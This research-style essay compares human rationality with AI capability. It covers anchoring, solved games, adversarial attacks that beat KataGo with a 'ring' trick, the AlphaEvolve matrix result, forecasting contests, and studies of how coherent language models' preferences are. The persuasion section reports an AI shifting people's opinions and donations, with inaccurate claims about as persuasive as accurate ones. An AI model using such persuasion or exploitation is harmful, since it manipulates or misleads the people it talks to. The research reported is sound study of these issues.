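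Falk Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues proposed in 2018 that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate step by step, stopping when another step is no longer worth the time. An invented example shows how this biases estimates toward the anchor. A dispatcher is estimating how long a delivery round will take. The true answer is 214 minutes, and she starts from yesterday's 150. Each adjustment halves the remaining error on average and takes effort worth 3 points. Each minute of error loses her 1 point. The first four adjustments save 32, 16, 8 and 4 points. A fifth would save only 2, so she stops at 210, still 4 minutes too close to her starting point.

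Experiments can test this account. If she lost 10 points for each adjustment, she should stop after two and be 16 minutes out. If she lost 4 points for each minute of error, she should make six adjustments and be only 1 minute out. She also doesn't know how far off her anchor is, so she has to choose a number of steps that suits a typical case. Four steps leave a sixteenth of any error, so a more distant anchor should cause a larger bias. Lieder and his colleagues varied the penalties for time and for error separately in two experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter.

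The theory explains why people stop adjusting too soon, but a reasoner who was using her effort well would hardly start from a number that a wheel had just produced. She might assume that an experimenter who mentions a number has a reason to, though that assumption is less plausible when she has watched the wheel spin. Stanovich and West's results are also hard to square with the theory. If clever people can adjust more quickly, they should end up closer to the truth, but anchoring was among the errors that were unrelated to ability.

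Griffiths gives a similar account of why people overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. Suppose a swim has a 1% chance of an injury worth −1,000 points and is otherwise worth 5 points. Its expected value is about −5, so staying on the beach is better. If you imagine five outcomes in proportion to their probability, you will miss the injury 95% of the time and go in. If you instead imagine them in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter, about two thirds of the outcomes you imagine will be injuries. If you correct for this when you add up the five results, you will stay on the beach 79% of the time. But if someone asks you how common such injuries are, you will probably give far too high an estimate.

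When Griffiths presented this idea, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them. A lack of time to think doesn't explain their behaviour. Griffiths replied that he wasn't trying to explain every kind of poor behaviour. The evidence from the Linda experiments is also mixed. A $4 reward reduced errors, as expected if people had been saving effort. But when Marshall and Meins had students think aloud, which should slow them down, the students made fewer errors only in problems about people, not in those about poker chips. Some of them may not have known how to combine the two probabilities.

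### Three different gaps

Much of the disagreement about human rationality comes from comparing people with different standards, as Stuart Armstrong points out in *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational*. He imagines a measure of everything people want, including wealth, friendship and happiness, on which an agent acting at random scores 0 and an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation expects to score 1. The ideal reasoner could work out cures for diseases from physics and a few research papers, or write a superintelligent program to do the rest. Armstrong guesses that a person might score 1/10<sup>100</sup> or less on this scale.

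People look very rational compared with an agent that acts at random. Suppose that walking to a door takes 20 actions, each with one wrong alternative. A random agent would get there about once in a million attempts. A person who makes 333 such choices correctly reaches an outcome that a random agent would reach less than once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. Armstrong's figures are only illustrations, but they support his conclusion that "how rational are humans?" has no answer until someone specifies a comparison and a measure.

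The gap between people and ideal rationality is therefore enormous, and the laboratory errors make up very little of it. Even if everyone answered the Linda problem correctly, people would be little closer to deriving medicine from physics.

A second comparison is with the best that a human brain could do. A reader of Armstrong's essay remarked that nobody calls a man irrational for failing to fly away from a lion. Another replied that the phrase "within the limits of their intelligence" can excuse any failure. In experiments, a small reward, feedback, or a table of counts improves people's performance, so they are not always at their limit. But bounded optimality concerns the program as a whole. The best program for a brain might still get the Linda problem wrong when nothing depends on the answer, if judging by resemblance works quickly and well enough the rest of the time. The size of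 this gap is unknown because nobody knows which programs a brain can run.

People also fall short because they never consider some of the better options open to them. Armstrong thinks we seem rational to ourselves partly because we compare only a tiny fraction of the available actions. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors in his Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Chlorine had been available for decades. Earlier doctors may have chosen sensibly among their usual treatments, but even a perfect choice among them would have made little difference.

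### What would carry over to a machine

Some human errors come from limits that computers don't have. A program can multiply 0.25 by 0.75 exactly and apply Bayes' rule to a test result in less than a millionth of a second, provided it recognises the problem. The anchoring bias also shrinks when each adjustment carries a smaller penalty. If the dispatcher lost 0.003 points per adjustment instead of 3, she would make 14 adjustments and her estimate would be off by about a quarter of a second. If the resource-rational account is correct, faster machines should therefore show much less of this bias without any change in their design.

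Other errors come from evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction over health in old age. For example, a taste for sugar helped when food was scarce. An AI didn't evolve, but it may keep habits that helped in training and don't suit its work. Human goals are also unusually complicated. A summary of a paper by Stanovich, posted as *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals*, reports that other animals mostly obey the axioms of rational choice, and that this is easier for simpler minds. People notice more about the context of a choice, care about what it symbolises, and judge their own desires. Adam Bales made a similar point about AI systems that have more preferences to reconcile. Humans are less consistent than these animals but far more capable, which is evidence against any simple rule that consistency rises with capability.

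A last group of limits applies to every reasoner. Given those variances, no unbiased weighting of the 55 mm and 50 mm readings has a variance below 0.8, however fast the computer. Reducing it further would require a better sensor or another measurement. Even a machine cannot check every long sequence of choices, so it has to pick which possibilities to consider. Another of Armstrong's readers expects every imperfect AI design to have its own shortcuts and therefore its own biases, which need not resemble ours. A system might always answer the Linda problem correctly and still make mistakes that people would find surprising.

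Machines may gain their largest advantage by finding options that people overlook, because a reasoner doesn't have to be consistent to find a new option. A delivery planner that considers cargo bikes for the old town could save more time than one that corrects every probability in its traffic forecast.

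## How much room there is above the best human performance

Games are the easiest place to judge how much people overlook, because researchers can sometimes work out the best possible result. They can then measure how far the best human is from the best program, and how far that program is from perfect play.

### Games with known answers

Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. One program worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. Others searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions. The forward search covered only about 10<sup>14</sup> positions, partly because proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good move for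 that player at each turn, but every possible reply by the opponent.

The best human checkers player was already close to perfect. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, though he may have made other losing mistakes that his opponents didn't notice. In 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, a program built by Schaeffer's group, but by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human. It wasn't perfect until the 2007 proof gave it a strategy that never loses. Even that strategy may not win when the opponent blunders, because the proof covers only the moves needed for a draw.

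Grandmasters had correctly guessed decades earlier that checkers was a draw, but human experts as a group had also made lasting mistakes. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, masters believed for 97 years that White always won from a certain position, and the program Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and nobody has solved it. Researchers do have tables that give the correct result for every position with up to six pieces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used one to check 880,000 moves from top tournaments and 24.6 million from amateur games online. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A simple formula roughly fits the results:

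$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{b}{c(n-b)+b}$$

where $n$ is the number of legal moves, $b$ is the number of those that are blunders, and $c$ is how many times likelier the player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit for $c$ was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If five of ten legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. If nine of the ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

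Players with higher ratings blundered less often, but the rate levelled off among the highest-rated players, so even the best players in the world fall measurably short of perfect play when only six pieces are left. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones.

A program with the table makes no mistakes in these positions, because it looks up the answer. Without a table, even very strong programs can make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to decide which moves to examine. *Chess AI* (2021) gave it a puzzle with a forced checkmate, and it had not found the checkmate after examining 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of its search on positions after a single first move. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game in which Leela missed a forced mate in five moves that a conventional chess program would typically find almost at once. These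 are isolated positions, so they don't give an error rate to compare with the grandmasters'.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Perfect play in the board game Go is far beyond any computer. In 2022 the strongest publicly available program, KataGo, played much better than the best professionals.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. This adversary played KataGo repeatedly, learning only from its own moves and using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

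Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer then added examples of the trick to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two of their own. For the first, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary to find new attacks and training KataGo to stop them. For the second, they built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the fault came from the network type. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three programs.

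| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

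The repairs helped, and after the nine rounds KataGo beat nearly every adversary it had trained against. One new adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. However, every repaired program still lost often to some new adversary, usually through another version of the ring trick. KataGo's developer confirmed in *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the results, that two attacks that looked different were also versions of this trick. Tseng and his colleagues suspect that the fault comes from learning by self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

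A program can therefore beat every professional and still be far from optimal, at least in positions its usual opponents never create. KataGo was not efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, because an amateur who saw it ignore the threat to its ring would have been right to call that a blunder. It does fit one of the exceptions he allowed, a fixed algorithm running on a lot of hardware.

Even with this fault, KataGo could have been close to the best program for playing ordinary opponents, because a weakness that none of them exploits barely lowers its average result. After 2022, though, anyone could learn the trick, so a program that had been nearly the best might no longer have been. In the nine-round repair, training adversaries to find attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

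### One multiplication fewer

Mathematicians have not found every improvement to their own methods either. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

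In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4x4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs, tests the results automatically and builds on the changes that score well. People soon improved on its method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system that allows halving, with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations such as additions.

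The new method doesn't reduce the total number of operations for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices. It takes 252, while Strassen's original method, used twice, takes 247 (49 multiplications and 198 additions or subtractions). The new method is useful when the 16 entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying those takes much more work than adding them. For matrices with 4,096 rows, a program can apply it six times over, which takes (48/49)<sup>6</sup>, or about 88%, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. The 2026 paper reports no measured gain in speed.

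The machine's record of 48 is about 2% lower than the human record, and that improvement took 56 years. Nobody knows how far 48 is from the minimum, and the 2026 paper does not claim that its method is optimal. One broken record also can't show how common such room for improvement is, because people hear less about the records that a search fails to break.

### Persuasion

Outside games and mathematics, people may be closer to the limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that chance causes much of the remaining error in many real-world tasks, and that people are already close to the lowest error rate possible. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

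*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

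Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and his colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

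These people's opinions could therefore move further than the best human persuaders moved them. But the human persuaders may have been nearly as persuasive as anyone typing at human speed can be. The experiments also barred them from pasting in prepared text, so a team with a good set of prepared answers might have narrowed the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams like that.

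The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interests. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to a children's charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p. Losing a few pence is a very mild sacrifice, though, and the effect was gone when the researchers offered another bonus about four and a half months later. Changes in opinion mostly faded too. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments involved strangers exchanging text, so a friend or a doctor talking face to face might do better than AI.

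### Forecasting and the part that is luck

In February 2026, people were still better than AI at forecasting. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, expected AI to pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. On September 5, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth.

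These rankings do not show how much more accurate the winner was. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still consider AI worse than the best humans at conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget.

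To see how much room is left, we have to separate skill from chance. Suppose an event has probability $p$ given the information available, and a forecaster gives it probability $f$. On the squared-error score used earlier for credences, her average is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is due to chance, and skill can't reduce it. If $p$ is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, her average score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. Only about a twentieth of that comes from her error, so a perfect forecaster with the same information would score only slightly better.

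Chance also affects who wins. If she competed against that perfect forecaster on 50 unrelated questions of this kind, she would still win about 22% of the time, and it would take several hundred questions to make that unlikely. One cup is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that several AI systems finished near the top and that the benchmark supports the same conclusion. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, but this calls for similar caution, because when enough people bet, a few will make huge gains by luck.

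More information can lower the part of the score that is due to chance. Suppose a document shows that half of these events have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the unavoidable part of the score falls from 0.21 to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. That drop of 0.04 is four times what the forecaster could gain by correcting her original mistake. Preseen's system did this kind of research for one cup question, reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People could be forecasting almost as well as possible from what they have time to read, and a machine that reads far more could still beat them easily.

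*AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The evidence against the persuasion prediction is fairly strong, though it comes from short text conversations. It is too early to judge the forecasting prediction, because we would also expect AI systems to match the best humans if both were close to the limit. If AI systems do much better than people on the same questions over the next few years, that will show that people were not near the limit. *Telling the Future* expects further gains, partly because the systems still can't open some web pages that people can read.

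Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument does not depend on these two predictions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

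## Whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable

A very capable system may still be inconsistent. KataGo, for example, could beat every professional Go player and still lose to amateurs who knew its weakness. Several groups have tested whether language models become more consistent as they improve, but their studies measure four different things.

A model has coherent preferences if its choices fit a single ranking. It has coherent probabilities if its estimates obey the rules of probability. It makes valid inferences if it draws only conclusions that follow from its premises. It shows run-to-run inconsistency if its answers or actions vary when it repeats a task.

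A model can improve on one kind of consistency and not on another. If it always gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance, it is consistent from run to run, but its probabilities are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%. A model that picks tea half the time and coffee half the time varies from run to run, but its preferences may still be coherent, since it may rank the two equally.

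### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported the best-known evidence that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each option.

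They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average, and the probability of choosing the first of two outcomes is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average utilities of the two outcomes, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their variances, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability (0 becomes 50%, and 1 becomes about 84%). For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 3 and 2 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the first about 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the others, the choices nearly follow a single ranking.

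The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and his colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models also chose more decisively, and the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest ones. That is far lower than the 25% expected from a model that tossed a coin once for each pair. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate would leave about 200,000 cycles for an adversary to look for.

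The models' choices also moved closer to expected utility. The value a model placed on a gamble came closer to the average value of its prizes, even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with an election. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

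### Changing the order, the wording and the strength of an option

Critics objected that some models choose by position. If a model always answers "A", it picks each option half the time once the options are swapped, and averaging over the two orders records this as indifference. Defenders of the method replied that some models express indifference by always choosing the same position. They may be right, but a user who asks only once gets a firm answer that depends on the order of the options.

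The results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Mazeika and his colleagues calculated "exchange rates" from the fitted utilities and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a comment quoted in a discussion of *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika said that letting models reason first brought these rates much closer to one for one. The person quoting him concluded that the effect disappears entirely, but Mazeika said only that it shrinks. Still, quick answers may poorly predict what a model would choose after reasoning.

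In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a harder test. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that chooses "the town gets a library" over "the town gets a swimming pool" should also choose "the town gets two libraries" over the pool. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model passed on a fixed statement if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one. The table shows how often models passed.

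| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model tested except GLM-4.5, but size did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60% of the time without reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one between 91% and 99% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which version was better.

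A single small dip counts as a failure on this test, but a model that always chose the swimming pool, however many libraries the town got, would pass. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed relatively little as the statements improved. With reasoning, only 58% of its results showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest figure for any model.

Ajayi and colleagues' results are compatible with a low rate of cycles among random outcomes. Small errors in a model's judgment will almost never change how it ranks two random outcomes, because most such pairs are far apart in value, but they will often change how it ranks neighbouring versions of one statement, which differ only slightly. The models' consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning, they passed 89% of the time on average when the statements concerned life and species, and 39% when they concerned personal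 freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text.

If models were only noisy, their choices would still follow one underlying ranking. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Under standard accounts of such noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven openly available models and found larger departures from this pattern than noise could explain, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. For example, in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

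Chawla and his colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. The company board's circular preferences also came from three consistent rankings, but each belonged to a different person. The number of rankings that best described a model's choices varied by model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for judging jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the dilemmas.

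Tests with narrower subjects also give conflicting results. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's frontier models got a perfect score for transitivity when choosing between portfolios. All the models did worst at keeping their comparison of two options the same when a third was added. On moral dilemmas, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that only 36 of 60 sets of choices by five models fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets.

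A model that shops for someone else could waste their money if its judgements of their preferences are inconsistent. If it estimates that a customer would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a book, it should also estimate that she would pay $15 to exchange the book for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce models' judgements of this kind. These judgements are predictions of a person's preferences, so a model could make them badly even if its own choices were coherent.

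### Whether a ranking affects what a model does

A ranking that fits a model's answers may have no effect on its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and got similar results. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

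Language models judged the two pieces of work without being told which outcome each was written for. They picked the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other factors did affect the quality of the work. Work written under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time against work written without that instruction, and work written for a harmful cause won 40.5% of the time against work written for no cause.

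These results make it risky to treat the fitted utilities as goals. But a conscientious human translator would also do equally good work for two sponsors even if she preferred one, but might act on that preference if she had to choose which one received the money. A better test would give a model control over an outcome during a realistic task and record which outcome it brought about.

### Probabilities, logic and a human bias

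To measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) calculates how much a trader could be sure of making by betting against them. The trader bets in a simulated market whose prices move as she buys, so even large inconsistencies bring in limited sums. For a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2 \ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

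where $a$ is the forecaster's probability for the claim, $b$ is the probability for its negation, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, the profit is zero. A forecaster fails the check if the profit is 0.01 or more. The earlier forecaster, with credences of 0.6 and 0.5, just fails at 0.0102.

The measure is stricter near certainty. Credences of 0.55 and 0.50 add up to 1.05 and pass easily, at 0.0025, while credences of 0.01 and 0.94 add up to 0.95 and fail, at 0.022. This is reasonable because the second pair implies that the same event has both a 1% and a 6% chance, a sixfold difference.

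A useless forecaster that gave 50% to every claim and its negation would always pass a check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economist's proposal for coherence tests of this kind, acknowledges that a model could satisfy all the axioms of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

Contradictions also appear in questions of fact. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two American cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. "Larger than" is transitive by definition, so if a model's answers about city sizes form a cycle, at least one is false. On both subjects, every model's answers departed from a single ranking by more than noise could explain. The models may still reason validly, because each comparison was a separate question, and a model might combine three population figures correctly if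 they were all in the same prompt.

More capable models can also move further from ideal rationality by becoming more like people. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. The more capable the model, the better its answers fit hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few months of delay and more gently after that. People tend to discount this way too.

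Such discounting can produce reversals. Suppose an agent values a reward at its amount divided by $1 + 0.1n$, where $n$ is the delay in months. Offered $1,000 now or $1,150 in two months, it values the later payment at about $958 and takes the $1,000. If both payments are a year further away, it values the smaller at about $455 and the larger at about $479, so it plans to wait for the larger, but a year later it will change its mind and take the $1,000. Mazeika and his colleagues did not test for reversals directly, because one option was always immediate. But if the fitted curves are right, greater capability made models' preferences more consistent across outcomes and less consistent across time.

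### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He doubted that a superintelligent system would relentlessly pursue one goal, because people are the most intelligent creatures we know and their goals conflict and change.

To test whether more intelligent entities behave more coherently, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked scientists he knew to rank 60 animals and other organisms, people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. Living creatures, organisations and AI models that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

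Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and its results are weak evidence. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have judged clever behaviour incoherent because they did not understand it. He also noted that a less coherent agent may be more effective. An agent with 10 units of ability that uses 80% of them coherently has 8 units working towards its goals, while an agent with 100 units that uses only 30% coherently has 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical response, similarly argues that the danger depends on how much influence a system has on its surroundings, and that coherence is the wrong measure of it.

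Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into bias and variance, as in the example of predicting unloading times. Here, though, they kept the model fixed and measured how its answers varied when it repeated a task. They defined error-incoherence as

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

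A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its errors all come from variation around the right answer.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In most tests, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. To study the effect of size, they compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance (inconsistency between a model's answers to the same question) made up a smaller share of the larger models' error. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

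The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks got closer to that point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

These are shares of the error, so a model's share can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, while a large one has 5 and 15. The large model varies much less from run to run, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 40% for the small model. The study therefore supports the prediction that the remaining failures on hard tasks will increasingly be erratic, but not the original hypothesis that more intelligent systems behave less coherently overall.

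The researchers infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right things, and they worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will remain as models improve and come to make up most of the error.

They also argue that we should not expect models to act as optimisers without considerable effort, because almost no possible systems of this general kind do. I find this argument weak by itself. Almost no possible strings of characters are working chess programs either, but programmers write chess programs because they set out to. The argument's strength depends on how strongly training selects for optimisers.

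### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models spend more computation on harder questions. In tests by Hägele and colleagues, models reasoned longest on the questions they most often got wrong, and their errors on those questions were the most erratic. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

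A model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong, so stopping early would not necessarily have made the long runs better. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget for all runs, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

On some tasks, however, models become less accurate when they reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and others, 2025). The effort-level tests described earlier also included tasks that models solved at low effort and failed at high effort. Models therefore use more computation on difficult questions, but not reliably on questions where it improves the answer.

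Averaging several answers reduces variance more predictably. Averaging the probabilities from several o4-mini answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. For the hypothetical large model, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 15 to about 2 and the total error from 20 to about 7, but would take eight times as much computation.

But averaging would not remove circular preferences if Chawla and colleagues are right about their origin. Suppose a model is equally likely to use each of the three board members' rankings. It then chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time each. If it takes the majority of 100 answers for each choice, it will almost always choose in this same circle, with very little variation between runs.

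### One model with two time horizons

Reliability also affects a common measure of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how difficult a task AI agents can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, mainly on software tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five.

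Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), citing the management professor Ethan Mollick. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and success falls along a standard logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, these figures imply a success rate of about 91% on one-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of about four minutes.

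Much of the gap may come from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency between runs of the same task. GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

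The figures are also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. It fits one curve to all of a model's results, so a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* suggested that this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it changed its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

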